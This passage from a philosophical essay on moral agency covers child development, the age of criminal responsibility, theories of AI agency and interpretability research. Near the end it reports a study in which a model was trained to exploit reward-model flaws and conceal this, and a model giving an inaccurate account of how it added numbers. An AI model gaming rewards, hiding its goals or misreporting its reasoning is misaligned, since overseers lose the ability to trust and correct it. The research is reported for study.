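Laurent gave his father better evidence a few months later. In *The Origins of Intelligence in Children*, Piaget describes holding out a matchbox while blocking it with his hand. At six months Laurent tried to reach over the hand. At seven months and thirteen days he hit the hand, as though to knock it out of the way, and then took the box. He already knew how to hit and grasp things, but hitting one thing in order to grasp another was new. Piaget thought such acts became typical between about eight and twelve months and regarded them as the first clearly intelligent behaviour.

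This resembles the brainless frog that used its other foot to wipe away the acid, so it may not show that Laurent had a goal in mind. As with the rat and its pellets, a better test is to change how much the child wants the outcome. *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development* describes a version for small children in which a child learns two actions with different effects, then chooses between them after the experimenter has made one effect less attractive.

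Klossek, Russell and Dickinson published such a test in 2008, in *The Control of Instrumental Action Following Outcome Devaluation in Young Children Aged Between 1 and 4 Years*. The children touched pictures on a screen to play different video clips, then watched one kind of clip repeatedly until it lost its appeal. Afterwards, the older children touched the picture for that clip less often than the other picture. The youngest, who were under about two, touched both pictures about as often as before.

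On this evidence, goal-directed control appears at around the second birthday, more than a year after Laurent knocked his father's hand aside. It may be present earlier, since a toddler who has it could still fail the test because he confuses which picture plays which clip or never tires of the clip.

The result is still awkward for anyone who ranks creatures by the complexity of their brains. A moderately trained rat passes this sort of test, though a one-year-old child has hundreds of times as many nerve cells. The tasks differ too much for a fair comparison, but the child clearly does not lack nerve cells.

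### Telling good from bad

Moral judgement once seemed to begin in infancy. In 2007 Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed babies a wooden figure with eyes, which repeatedly tried and failed to climb a hill. A second figure sometimes pushed it up from behind, and a third sometimes pushed it back down. When the experimenter offered the babies the helper and the hinderer, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper.

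Other researchers objected that the climber bounced at the top of the hill after being helped, so babies may simply like whatever goes with bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied with experiments that tested bouncing against a social cue, the direction of the climber's gaze. She found that the babies' preference depended on whether the climber looked towards the top of the hill, which would help them see what it was trying to do.

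However, the basic result has not held up well. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone tried to repeat it with detailed advice from Hamlin in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), and exactly half of their 32 infants reached for the helper. In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), ManyBabies 4, a collaboration of 37 laboratories, tested 1,018 babies and analysed the choices of 567, aged five and a half to ten and a half months. About 49 per cent of those who saw the hill scene chose the helper. In a comparison scene, where the figures pushed a lifeless object up or down, about 56 per cent chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

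A preference may still show up in other ways. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports that babies looked longer at a helper in a scene about a ball, and suggests that looking may be a more sensitive measure than reaching. Bednarski and colleagues also mention an experiment in which eight-month-olds learned that looking at an aggressive character would cause it to be punished, and then looked at it. But even if every baby had reached for the helper, this would show only that babies like helpers. A baby can prefer one figure to another without thinking the other has done wrong, just as he can prefer his mother to a stranger.

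Children old enough to talk about wrongdoing often judge it strangely. In *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), Piaget told children about a boy who opens a door when his mother calls him to dinner and breaks fifteen cups on a tray he didn't know was behind it. A second boy breaks one cup while climbing up to take jam when his mother is out. Younger children often said the first boy was naughtier because he had broken more cups. Older ones usually chose the second because of what he was trying to do. Piaget found both kinds of answer in children under ten.

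The stories do not cleanly isolate intention. Neither boy means to break a cup, so a child who cares about intentions has to weigh fifteen cups broken by accident against one broken by accident during an attempted theft. The large difference in damage may also distract young children from intentions they could otherwise take into account.

Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues avoided this problem in *The Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgment* (2013). They told children between four and eight about people who meant well but caused harm, and people who meant harm but failed to cause it. They asked whether each person was naughty and whether the person should be punished, two questions that Piaget had not separated. With age, children paid more attention to intentions when answering both questions. The change came first in their judgements of naughtiness and later in their judgements about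 punishment.

If children had only got better at working out what other people were thinking, both kinds of judgement should have changed together. Cushman and colleagues conclude that children reorganise their moral ideas and come to think more like adults. Adults also judge wrongness mainly by intention but let the outcome affect the punishment. If two people each throw a stone off a bridge without looking and only one stone hits a cyclist, most adults would punish its thrower more, while admitting that both people behaved equally badly.

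A child can judge other people without being answerable for himself. In *I Should but I Won't* (2013), Smith, Blake and Harris gave children aged three to eight some stickers that they could share. Even the youngest said they ought to give half to another child, but children usually did so only at seven or eight. Younger children correctly predicted that they would keep more for themselves.

In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, a four-year-old who does this recognises a moral reason but doesn't act on it. He would probably pass their test anyway, since he would give away half if his mother were standing over him, and their theory requires only one such case. Yet few people would blame him as they would blame a selfish adult. Like the case of Fred's agoraphobia, this suggests that their condition is too weak. A child's responsibility should also depend on how readily he can do what he sees he should.

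Parents tell children off before the children have this ability. When Nailer told off his elder daughter, he was probably treating her as slightly more responsible than she was, which is one way children learn to be responsible. This gives some support to the view that social practice draws the line between reflex and moral agency, because a child whom nobody asks for an explanation might never learn to give one. But it doesn't show that practice is enough, since no amount of telling off would teach a newborn to explain itself.

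### Reasoning before restraint

Some of the relevant abilities are still far from mature at sixteen. In the largest comparison, *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity* (2019), Icenogle and colleagues tested more than 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in eleven countries. On average, reasoning and memory reached adult levels at about 16, and self-restraint after 18. *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context* places psychosocial maturity in the twenties and describes its main parts as controlling impulses, thinking about the future, resisting peer pressure and wanting fewer thrills.

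An earlier study of more than 900 people in the same age range found a similar gap. A common explanation is that brain regions that respond to rewards mature before those that control impulses. If so, a sixteen-year-old would differ from an adult more when he is excited or with friends than when he is answering questions alone in a quiet room.

These are averages, and some fourteen-year-olds are more cautious than some forty-year-olds. The researchers also compared people of different ages rather than following the same people as they grew up. But if the gap is real, a boy of sixteen may be able to explain as well as his parents why he shouldn't race a friend's car, and still be worse than they are at refusing. If he races it, he still seems responsible, but it is fairer to blame him somewhat less than an adult because doing the right thing was harder for him.

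### Where the law draws a line

An eleven-year-old who smashes a shop window can be prosecuted in England but not in Scotland. The minimum age of criminal responsibility in England and Wales has been 10 since 1963. Scotland passed a law in 2019 to raise its minimum from 8 to 12, which took full effect in 2021. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child recommends at least 14, as The Justice Gap's *Ministers to look at age of criminal responsibility* notes. The Committee believes that children of 12 and 13 are still developing the capacity for abstract reasoning and are unlikely to understand the effects of their actions or the criminal proceedings that follow.

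English law used to draw the line less sharply. Until 1998, the prosecution had to prove that a defendant aged 10 to 13 knew his actions were seriously wrong. This rule applied in 1993 at the trial of Robert Thompson and Jon Venables, who were ten when they killed two-year-old James Bulger. The jury convicted them, so it must have thought they knew their actions were seriously wrong. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights held that their trial had been unfair because they could not take part in it effectively. The court did not object to setting the age of criminal responsibility at 10.

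Those two findings are consistent. A child may understand that killing is wrong well before he can follow the evidence against him, instruct a lawyer or explain himself in court. If accountability involves answering other people, those other abilities matter too, although a court demands far more of a child than a parent or teacher would.

Several places were reconsidering their minimum age of criminal responsibility in 2026. In May the British government published a white paper on youth justice, and The Justice Gap reported that the government would review the minimum age of 10. In June the Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, called for raising it to 14, which its report described as a "developmentally informed threshold" (quoted in LBC's *Minimum age of criminal responsibility 'should be raised from ten to 14'*). Offaly Independent's *‘Reckless’ to consider raising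 age of criminal responsibility* (2026) reported the same month that the Northern Ireland Assembly was about to debate a similar change, which the leader of the Democratic Unionist Party opposed.

Minnesota passed a law in 2024 that raised the minimum age for the juvenile delinquency system from 10 to 13, effective 1 August 2026. Rep. Ben Davis, a Republican opponent of the law, complains in EIN Presswire's *Rep. Ben Davis* that officials now have too few options when a twelve-year-old commits a violent act. But he also says that nobody wants to treat a child of that age like an adult. He and the law's supporters may disagree more about what a state should do with twelve-year-olds than about the children themselves.

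Much of the English argument is similarly practical. Legal Cheek's *Bar Council calls for age of criminal responsibility to be raised* (2026) reports that only 233 children aged 10 to 12 entered the criminal justice system for the first time in the year to March 2025, and that one went straight into custody. The Bar Council's chair, Kirsty Brimelow, argues that prosecuting young children makes them more likely to offend again. If she is right, that is a good reason to raise the age even if all ten-year-olds are moral agents.

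So the legal ages are weak evidence about when moral agency begins, and they don't follow any single capacity. A law that required adult reasoning would set the age at about 16, and one that required adult self-restraint would have to exempt university students. An age of 10 or 14 makes sense only if responsibility is a range property, which requires enough of each capacity rather than the adult amount.

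### What grows and what changes

The capacities develop at different ages. A baby can control where he looks before his first birthday but may not adjust his actions when what he wants changes until about two. He can say what is fair at three but doesn't act on it until seven or eight. At sixteen he can reason like an adult, but he takes some years more to restrain himself like one. At most ages in between, he is responsible for some things and not for others. People usually know this, and expect a six-year-old to own up to hitting his sister but not to foresee that a joke will humiliate her.

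Complexity does increase as children develop, at least by some measures. In *Complexity of modular neuromuscular control increases and variability decreases*, Sylos-Labini, La Scaleia and colleagues (2022) recorded the activity of eight leg muscles in people of different ages as they stepped, then found the smallest number of basic patterns that could be combined to account for that activity. Two patterns were enough for a typical newborn, because several muscles tended to switch on together, while a typical adult needed four.

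But the same recordings were more irregular in newborns, and the duration of their steps varied more than twenty times as much as in adults. A measure that rises with irregularity, such as Kolmogorov complexity, could therefore rank the newborn's stepping above the adult's. In *Synaptic Density in Human Frontal Cortex* (1979), the neurologist Peter Huttenlocher found that connections between nerve cells were densest at one to two years old, about 50 per cent above the adult level, and then thinned out until about sixteen. Density isn't the same as total number, but these figures don't seem to show a rise in complexity that would explain why people blame sixteen-year-olds and not toddlers.

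New forms of control explain the order of events better. When voluntary grasping replaces the reflex, the brain has begun to control a circuit that was already there. When a child stops touching the picture that plays a boring clip, his desires have begun to control his actions. When he finally shares his stickers, his view of what he ought to do has begun to control them too. Each of these steps may well require a more complicated brain, as a defender of the threshold claim can point out. But then complexity matters because of the control it makes possible, so only the version of the claim about organisation is still defensible.

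The adults whose grasp reflex returned after damage to a frontal lobe show how specific these forms of control can be. Suppose one of them grips a nurse's wrist when her hand brushes his palm, and can't let go. She wouldn't blame him for the grip, any more than she would blame a baby. But if he then insulted her, and the damage had left his judgement and self-restraint intact, she could reasonably blame him for the insult.

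## Whether artificial systems act or merely behave

Suppose the hospital where that nurse works uses a language-model agent to manage the staff rota. A language model is a program that continues text by predicting what is likely to come next. Such an agent connects the model to tools such as email and lets it carry out tasks by itself. The nurse asks to swap a shift, and the agent emails the whole ward that she is lazy. If a manager had sent that email, it would be an insult and she could blame him for it. The agent has behaved, since it produced an output, but it is harder to say whether it has acted.

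People already describe artificial systems as if they act for reasons. In August 2026, for example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ascribed a motive to AI agents in a report on an incident involving them. Such descriptions can help people predict what a system will do even if the descriptions aren't literally true, so their usefulness doesn't settle whether the system acts.

### Agents at one level and not at another

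Floridi and Sanders (2004) give the most permissive answer in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, where they count a system as an agent if it meets three conditions.

- **Interactivity.** The system and its surroundings affect each other.
- **Autonomy.** It can change its own state without a direct stimulus from outside.
- **Adaptability.** Its interactions can change the rules by which its state changes.

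Whether a system meets these conditions depends on which of its features an observer considers, which they call the level of abstraction. They illustrate this with a machine that the British researcher Donald Michie built from matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position it might face, and the beads in each box stand for the possible moves. The operator picks a bead at random and makes the move it stands for. After a loss he removes the beads he picked, after a draw he doubles them, and after a win he quadruples them. If a box holds four beads of different colours and the red one leads to a win, the chance of picking red next time rises from 25 per cent to 57 per cent (four beads in seven).

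Someone who watches a single game can't tell that the machine learns, so at that level it isn't an agent. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees its play improve, so at that level it is an agent. But an observer who can also see the beads finds only a fixed rule for adding and removing them, and at that level the machine isn't an agent.

Floridi and Sanders consider an agent a moral agent if it can cause moral good or evil. They imagine a human and a machine in a hospital, one of which kills a patient while the other cures one. If an observer at the chosen level of abstraction can't tell which is which, they argue, both are moral agents. They call this "mindless morality" because it requires no feelings, intentions or understanding. They also suggest judging such agents by a numerical threshold. If people agree that an email filter may misfile 2 per cent of messages, a filter that misfiles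 1.5 per cent is good and one that misfiles 3 per cent is bad. This threshold measures the filter's results and doesn't depend on its complexity.

Floridi and Sanders also separate accountability from responsibility, but differently from most philosophers. They call an agent accountable for good or evil if it is the source, and responsible only if it also had the right intentions. A search-and-rescue dog is accountable for saving a walker's life, even though the dog treats the search as a game. For philosophers who follow Watson, accountability is the more demanding idea, because it makes blame fair. So the rota agent could be accountable for the email in Floridi and Sanders's sense without being open to blame. They suggest that people should repair, disconnect or delete a harmful system, and compare this to raising a river's banks after a flood. The comparison is apt, but it weakens the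 case for calling the system a moral agent, because people can't address complaints to a river.

The usual objection to this theory is that people can choose the level that gives the answer they want. An email filter may be an agent for customers who can't read its code but a mere mechanism for the programmer who can. A language model raises the same problem. Its replies change as a conversation goes on, but its connection strengths normally stay fixed during use, so whether it is adaptable depends on whether the observer looks at those strengths.

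Floridi and Sanders can reply, correctly, that some levels serve a given purpose better than others. But a company that wants to avoid complaints about its software also has a purpose, and a level at which the software is the moral agent would serve it. Their theory also implies, awkwardly, that a scientist who could see every connection in someone's brain, and the fixed laws by which those connections strengthen, would have to stop calling that person an agent.

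### Profiles instead of a single test

Whether an artificial system acts may not be a yes-or-no question. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung describes agency along five dimensions, which give each system a profile. The table applies his definitions to a thermostat, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, and the rota agent.

| Dimension | Thermostat | Chess program | Rota agent |
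|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal-directedness:** seeking certain states in varied situations | Minimal at most | Clear | Clear |
| **Autonomy:** starting up unprompted, and learning | Starts by itself but learns nothing | Waits for a game, but learned its own strategy | Needs a task, then continues alone |
| **Efficacy:** affecting the world without human help | Heats a room | Changes only a virtual board | Changes the rota and sends email |
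| **Planning:** making decisions that depend on one another over time | None | Many moves ahead | Several steps ahead |
| **Intentionality:** acting for reasons | None | Probably none | Disputed |

The upper end of the first dimension requires goal-directed control, the capacity that outcome devaluation experiments test for in rats. Intentionality is the most demanding dimension. Dung thinks a system qualifies if it has beliefs, can reflect on its reasons as reasons, and endorses or revises them as a result. He doesn't assume that any of this requires phenomenal consciousness.

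On this account, one system is more of an agent than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Only the thermostat affects the physical world and only the chess program plans, so neither is more of an agent overall. The thermostat's ability to heat a room may not count, because Dung holds that a system must have at least a minimal goal before it can score on anything else. Formal tests of goal pursuit leave it unclear whether a thermostat has a goal.

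Profiles are more informative than a verdict, but they don't show how much each dimension matters. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving her eyes, scores very low on efficacy, yet she could dictate a cruel letter and be entirely to blame for it. So adding up a system's scores can't establish whether it is a moral agent. This doesn't refute Dung, who is explaining agency in general and sets moral agency aside. Intentionality matters most for blame, and it is the hardest dimension to assess in a language model.

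The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton also think in terms of profiles. Their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026) lists seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. A motion-sensitive light switch has hardly any agency, because it only gives a fixed response to a stimulus, like a knee-jerk reflex. But they see little reason to deny that a robot vacuum cleaner has some claim to agency if it learns the layout of a room and starts itself when it detects dust. A speck of dust drifting along the same path would have none of these capacities.

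Chai and Railton grant considerably more agency to some present systems. A chatbot that only answers prompts falls well short of the agency that interests them, but an agent built on the same model can take the initiative. When someone asks for a cinema ticket, the agent can look up showings, read reviews, consider films the person has liked, and buy the ticket. People still set most of the final goals, while the system works out intermediate goals and plans. Chai and Railton leave open how far such systems can genuinely reason about what would happen if things were different. They also say that chatbots lack a unified self, consciousness and emotion, and only simulate traits such as supportiveness.

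The ticket purchase seems to meet all but the first of Kelley's conditions for control. It isn't a fluke, since the system would have bought a different ticket if the person had asked for one, and the system's record of the request helps to explain what it bought. But the first condition requires an aim that belongs to the agent and not merely to one of its parts, and it is doubtful that the system had one. Even if the rota agent had such an aim when it sent the email, it might have controlled sending the words without controlling the insult, like a person who offends a friend by accident.

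### Whose goals they are

Some philosophers think these accounts leave out what makes a goal the system's own. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) set three conditions for being an agent, with a bacterium swimming towards sugar as their model case.

1. **Individuality.** The system's own activity produces and maintains it. The bacterium makes its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings.
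2. **Normativity.** Because it has to keep itself going, some things are good or bad for it. Sugar feeds the bacterium, while some chemicals would break down its membrane.
3. **Interactional asymmetry.** The system is the source of its dealings with its surroundings and adjusts them by those standards. The bacterium changes direction to reach more sugar.

The third condition excludes benefits that happen to someone. When a nurse turns a patient over in bed, the movement may benefit the patient, but he hasn't acted.

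Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models fail the first two conditions completely. Engineers keep a model running, and nothing is good or bad for it. It can make errors only by a standard its developers imposed. A bare model also does badly on the third, because it waits for a prompt. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. They concede that memory, plans and tools help a model meet the third condition, but not the other two. They describe a chatbot as a "library-that-talks", and they would class the rota agent's email as an operation, meaning a series of events that people can interpret by its function.

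They also admit that language models easily count as agents for functionalists, who define mental states by their role in processing information. Much of this dispute is therefore about what agency is, and better knowledge of how the models work might not end it.

One of their arguments seems weak. They say a language model can find its own mistakes when asked but never does so unprompted, yet they also describe newer "reasoning" models that have planning and self-checking built in. They could answer that such a model still checks itself against somebody else's standard.

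A more serious objection is that people often act against their own survival. A hunger striker is plainly an agent, though he is starving the body that keeps him alive. Barandiaran and Almendros think people also maintain a second, psychological identity, made up of habits and projects that support one another, so the hunger striker may be acting to remain the person he takes himself to be. This is a good reply, but it means the relevant self-maintenance needn't be biological, which makes it harder to rule out agency in software with a lasting memory.

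Self-maintenance also brings a system no closer to moral agency. The bacterium meets all three conditions, but nobody blames it for what it does. A rota agent that protected its own power supply would be more like a bacterium, and probably more dangerous, but it would be no better at recognizing why the email was hurtful.

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also start from the example of a bacterium and conclude that present AI systems lack even basic agency. They argue mainly that these systems pursue objectives that other people set. They compare the systems to people shaped by an oppressive upbringing, except that the systems, unlike those people, can't critically examine the values they have absorbed.

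But a bacterium didn't choose its goals either. Evolution gave it the goal of survival, and it can't reflect on whether survival is worthwhile. If having goals from outside disqualifies a language model from basic agency, it should disqualify the bacterium too. The argument is stronger against full autonomy, which Formosa and colleagues say requires people to be able to revise their values and to have worthwhile options. They cite the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a man stuck in a pit who is hardly directing his own life, because he can choose only whether to drink a drop of water now or later. The remaining argument against a language model's basic agency is that a bacterium continually adjusts to its surroundings, but this seems to be a matter of degree.

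Formosa and colleagues are more open-minded about the future. They compare a toaster that burns your hand, one whose designers added a warning light to prevent burns, and an imaginary one that turns on its light because it has worked out that it ought to warn people. Only the third is a candidate for moral agency, and a serious candidate would have to weigh moral considerations across a wide range of new situations, which no toaster could do. They do not rule out that a system combining training with explicit moral principles could achieve a limited moral agency without consciousness. Semler argues directly for that possibility, and Véliz denies it.

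Such a system would be a moral agent without being a moral patient, like the unfeeling robot that Semler's view allows. Floridi and Sanders had dismissed that combination as unrealistic because they pictured a being that affects the world but can't be affected by anything, like Aristotle's God. But people could dent an unfeeling robot, interrupt it or switch it off without wronging it.

### Sampling and choosing

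A system might have goals of its own and still not stand behind anything it does. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, treats this as the main obstacle to holding language models responsible.

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments.
2. Making commitments requires states that mean something to the agent itself, and the ability to regard its actions as its own.
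3. That kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models lack both of the things in premise 2.
5. So they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Keshet explains the first part of premise 2 by contrasting a thermometer with a person. If someone thinks there is a dog in the yard and there isn't, she is mistaken. If a thermometer reads 22°C in a freezing room, it is only malfunctioning, because the reading means something only to the people who use it.

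The title refers to how a language model produces text. At each step the model gives every possible next word-piece a score, *z*, and converts the scores into probabilities. The usual formula is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where *T*, the temperature, controls how much the output varies. The program then draws one word-piece at random according to these probabilities. Imagine that the rota agent has written "She is" and that only three words are possible: "busy", with a score of 2, "tired", with 1, and "lazy", with 0. At a temperature of 1, their chances are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of "lazy" falls below 2 per cent. If the program always takes the highest-scoring word, it will never write "lazy" here.

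Keshet is right that a random draw like this is not a choice. The same model can run without randomness, and that wouldn't change whether it is an author. But Keshet also describes the models as "fully characterized by probabilistic input-output mappings", as if this helped to show that they don't choose. Nobody knows whether brains can also be completely described in terms of probabilities. If they can, and such a description excludes choice, then no one has ever chosen anything. Yet even if a scientist could have calculated from the state of Nora's brain that she was 70 per cent likely to take the £40 from the charity shop's till, she would still have thought it over and taken it.

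Keshet could accept this, because probability isn't part of the numbered argument, and he holds that free will doesn't depend on indeterminism. So the argument depends on whether a model's states mean anything to it and whether it owns what it does.

On meaning, Keshet stresses that developers train the models to predict text, which rewards them for capturing statistical patterns and not for understanding. He adds that models with cameras or microphones still rely heavily on patterns in text. This is some evidence against understanding, but the goal of training doesn't determine everything a system acquires. Natural selection favours reproduction, yet it produced people who care about chess. Keshet answers functionalists that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't prove that a system's states mean anything to it. Block's look-up table supports him on this point, but functionalists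 also care about what happens between input and output. Experiments on the internal workings of language models bear on this question more directly than the training goal does.

The argument about ownership seems stronger. Keshet points out that a model may insist in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another produce an excuse for breaking them, without treating either statement as binding. People are inconsistent too, but a friend can confront someone with both statements, expect her to give one up, and hold her to the answer later. A commitment has to last longer than one conversation, so if the rota agent promises the nurse Christmas off and starts the next week with no record of it, little in the system could count as breaking its word.

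Developers can give an agent a record of its promises and make it consult that record. The agent would then have part of what Keshet requires, though it would remain unclear whether the promises were its own commitments or just stored instructions. On Fischer and Ravizza's original account, ownership also requires seeing oneself as a fair target of blame. A language model can write "I take full responsibility", but that alone doesn't show that it sees itself that way.

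### Who answers for the email

Keshet leaves responsibility with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use these systems. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) usefully distinguishes causing an outcome from being morally responsible for it, which requires control over the choice between options. The rota agent caused the email whether or not it had that control, but this doesn't settle the nurse's question of who owes her an explanation.

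Floridi and Sanders point out that it can be hard to find a responsible person, because large teams write software, often from components that others made, and different people maintain it afterwards. Programs can also interact in ways nobody predicted. Floridi and Sanders think that accepting the system itself as the source of the harm would end a fruitless search for a guilty individual. But it might also end the search too early and let designers escape blame, as Véliz worries. If we know that the agent sent the email, we have reason to ask why it had access to everyone's address.

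Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is not a property of an individual system alone. That fits the hospital case well, because the email depended on the model, the manager's instructions and the connection to the mailing list. But even if agency belongs to the whole arrangement, blame needn't be spread evenly across it, since the manager, unlike the mailing list, can answer a complaint.

Chai and Railton suggest that the law could hold AI agents accountable much as it does corporations. A corporation has no unified mind or moral emotions, yet courts can fine it or break it up. They think an agent need only be able to pursue goals, follow or violate norms, and respond to incentives. The comparison shows that legal accountability doesn't require consciousness, but corporations own property, and they contain people who lose money when the company pays a fine and who can change what it does.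 The rota agent owns nothing, and the hospital could replace it with an identical copy the same afternoon. A law could require insurance for each agent, but people would pay the premiums, so the incentive would work through them.

The reasoning that courts applied to Ryan's rifle and Decina's car is more helpful for assigning blame. If the manager left the agent connected knowing that it had already sent abusive emails, the nurse can blame him for that decision, even if he was asleep when this email went out. If the developer had seen such messages in testing and concealed them from the hospital, the developer bears most of the blame. If everyone took reasonable care and nobody could have foreseen the email, there may be no one to blame. The hospital could still owe the nurse a correction sent to the whole ward, and compensation if the email kept her from being promoted, because people can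 owe a remedy for harm that wasn't their fault.

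## What the insides of language models show

We can't tell from the word "lazy" in the nurse's email whether anything inside the agent that wrote it represented a goal, a reason for choosing that word, or the hurt it would cause. Researchers can now look for some of these things directly, by reading a model's internal activity and changing it to see what happens to the output.

A language model splits text into word-pieces and turns each piece into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a series of layers. In each layer, some components carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and others process the information at each position. The last layer produces scores that the program uses to pick the next piece, and the procedure repeats with that piece added. The model's weights (the strengths of its connections) do not change as it writes a reply.

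### Fixed weights and changing replies

The fixed weights suggest that a language model belongs in Class II, where a fixed rule transforms the input and earlier inputs can leave a state behind. The weights would be the rule, and the conversation so far would be the state. But suppose the nurse tells the rota agent that from now on "early" means a shift starting at six. If she later asks for an early, she gets a different result from the one she would have got before. The agent's own replies also become part of the text it processes next. If F is the fixed computation and c is the conversation so far, then

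Rₜ = F(cₜ, Iₜ), and cₜ₊₁ is cₜ with Iₜ and Rₜ added to the end.

We could instead treat F and the conversation together as the rule, T. Each response would then change the rule applied to the next input, as Class III requires. As with the memristors, the classification depends on what we count as state and what we count as rule.

Kagan and colleagues do not classify language models, so this is an application of the three classes and not a published finding. Their examples don't settle which class language models belong to. They put artificial recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves, in Class III, although engineers often run such networks with fixed weights after training. Even if language models belong in Class III, they may not be agents, because membership is necessary for agency but not sufficient.

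### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used poetry to test whether a program that writes one word-piece at a time can plan ahead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected to find that it had improvised until the last word and only then chosen one that rhymed and made sense.

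To check whether the model planned its rhymes in advance, the researchers built a more readable substitute for it out of 30 million "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began.

The team then suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break in the original model, and it wrote a line that led up to "habit" instead. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. A couplet about moonlight, for example, ended with a green meadow instead of a peaceful night. The rest of the line changed to suit the new ending. In the rabbit poem, the intervention worked only at the line break.

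This result is relevant to Kelley's conditions for control. Just as the boy who winked would have closed his left eye if he had aimed to, the model wrote "green" when the researchers gave it a plan for "green". So the plan helps to explain the line, and the two do not match by luck. But Kelley also requires the aim to belong to the agent and not merely to one of its parts, and the experiment does not show whether the plan belongs to the model as a whole.

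Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tool may have missed planned words in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. Their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Other models may not plan in this way. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui studied three families of models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, in more than ten sizes. In all three families, a simple detector could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break, and it worked better in larger models. But they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information. A network can contain information that doesn't affect what it writes, just as the woman who whistles because she is cheerful can have a reason to annoy her brother without whistling for that reason.

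The finding extends to a newer Claude model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used a method that links patterns of internal activity to words the model could go on to say. When the model was completing a couplet about a soldier marching into the night, the pattern for "fight" was active at the start of the second line. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "light", the line ended with "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the planned rhyme also affected the word before it.

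### Pursuing a goal or repeating a habit

A system that fails at a task may have the goal but lack the ability. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) try to separate the two by measuring how fully a model uses its abilities towards a given goal. Suppose tests of the rota agent's separate skills suggest that it could fill nine shifts in ten, but it fills only six when given the whole job. The gap between six and nine would count against its goal-directedness, but the shifts it lacked the skills to fill would not.

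One study tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks that required combining several abilities, and found that most were not fully goal-directed. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the result may not hold for current ones. It also would not show that the tested models lacked goals, since people have goals at work even though few use all their abilities there.

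*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports tests of how well an agent keeps pursuing a goal when its surroundings change. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally hard, and with having to reach one goal in order to reach another. But harder tasks and irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected it. This is reasonable evidence for Dung's first dimension of agency, seeking certain states in varied situations. It does not show that the agent's behaviour depends on how much it values the outcome, which outcome devaluation tests in rats.

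A model with a hidden goal is a closer comparison to the rats. Developers often use a second program, called a reward model, to score a language model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues trained a model on text about supposed flaws in reward models, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and to conceal this. It also began to exploit the flaws it had not been trained to exploit. For example, when asked for a poem, it would add a verse about having written it.

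When Lindsey and colleagues examined this model, they found a feature for the flaws that was active in all 100 short dialogues they tried, whatever the subject. Suppressing the features related to the flaws reduced the chance of the extra verse from about 48 to 12 per cent. But when someone asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate" mainly through other connections that linked recipes directly to chocolate. Training had taught it to recommend chocolate but not to add the verse.

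The practised answer looks more like a habit and the verse more like the pursuit of a goal, even though both came from the same network. But the comparison with the overtrained rat is incomplete, because nobody gave the model a reason to stop pursuing high scores. The goal still had some influence on the practised answer, since suppressing the features for the flaws changed "Chocolate" to "vegetables".

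In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues did vary how good an outcome was supposed to be. They showed a model a series of choices between A and B, the last of which was A, told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and instructed it to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch. It chose A again after "happy" and B after "sad". Patterns for words such as "repeat" or "switch" were active before it answered, and swapping them reversed its choice, so the choice depended on an internal assessment of what to do next. But the model had only read that it was sad, and it could have followed the instruction without wanting anything, whereas a rat that has been sick after eating pellets no longer wants them.

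### Asking a model why

Anscombe's test involves asking "Why?" about an action, and a language model will nearly always answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 and then asked how it had got 95. It wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Inside the model, however, two processes had run in parallel. One estimated that the sum was about 92, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ended in 5. Together they gave 95. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, separately from learning to add.

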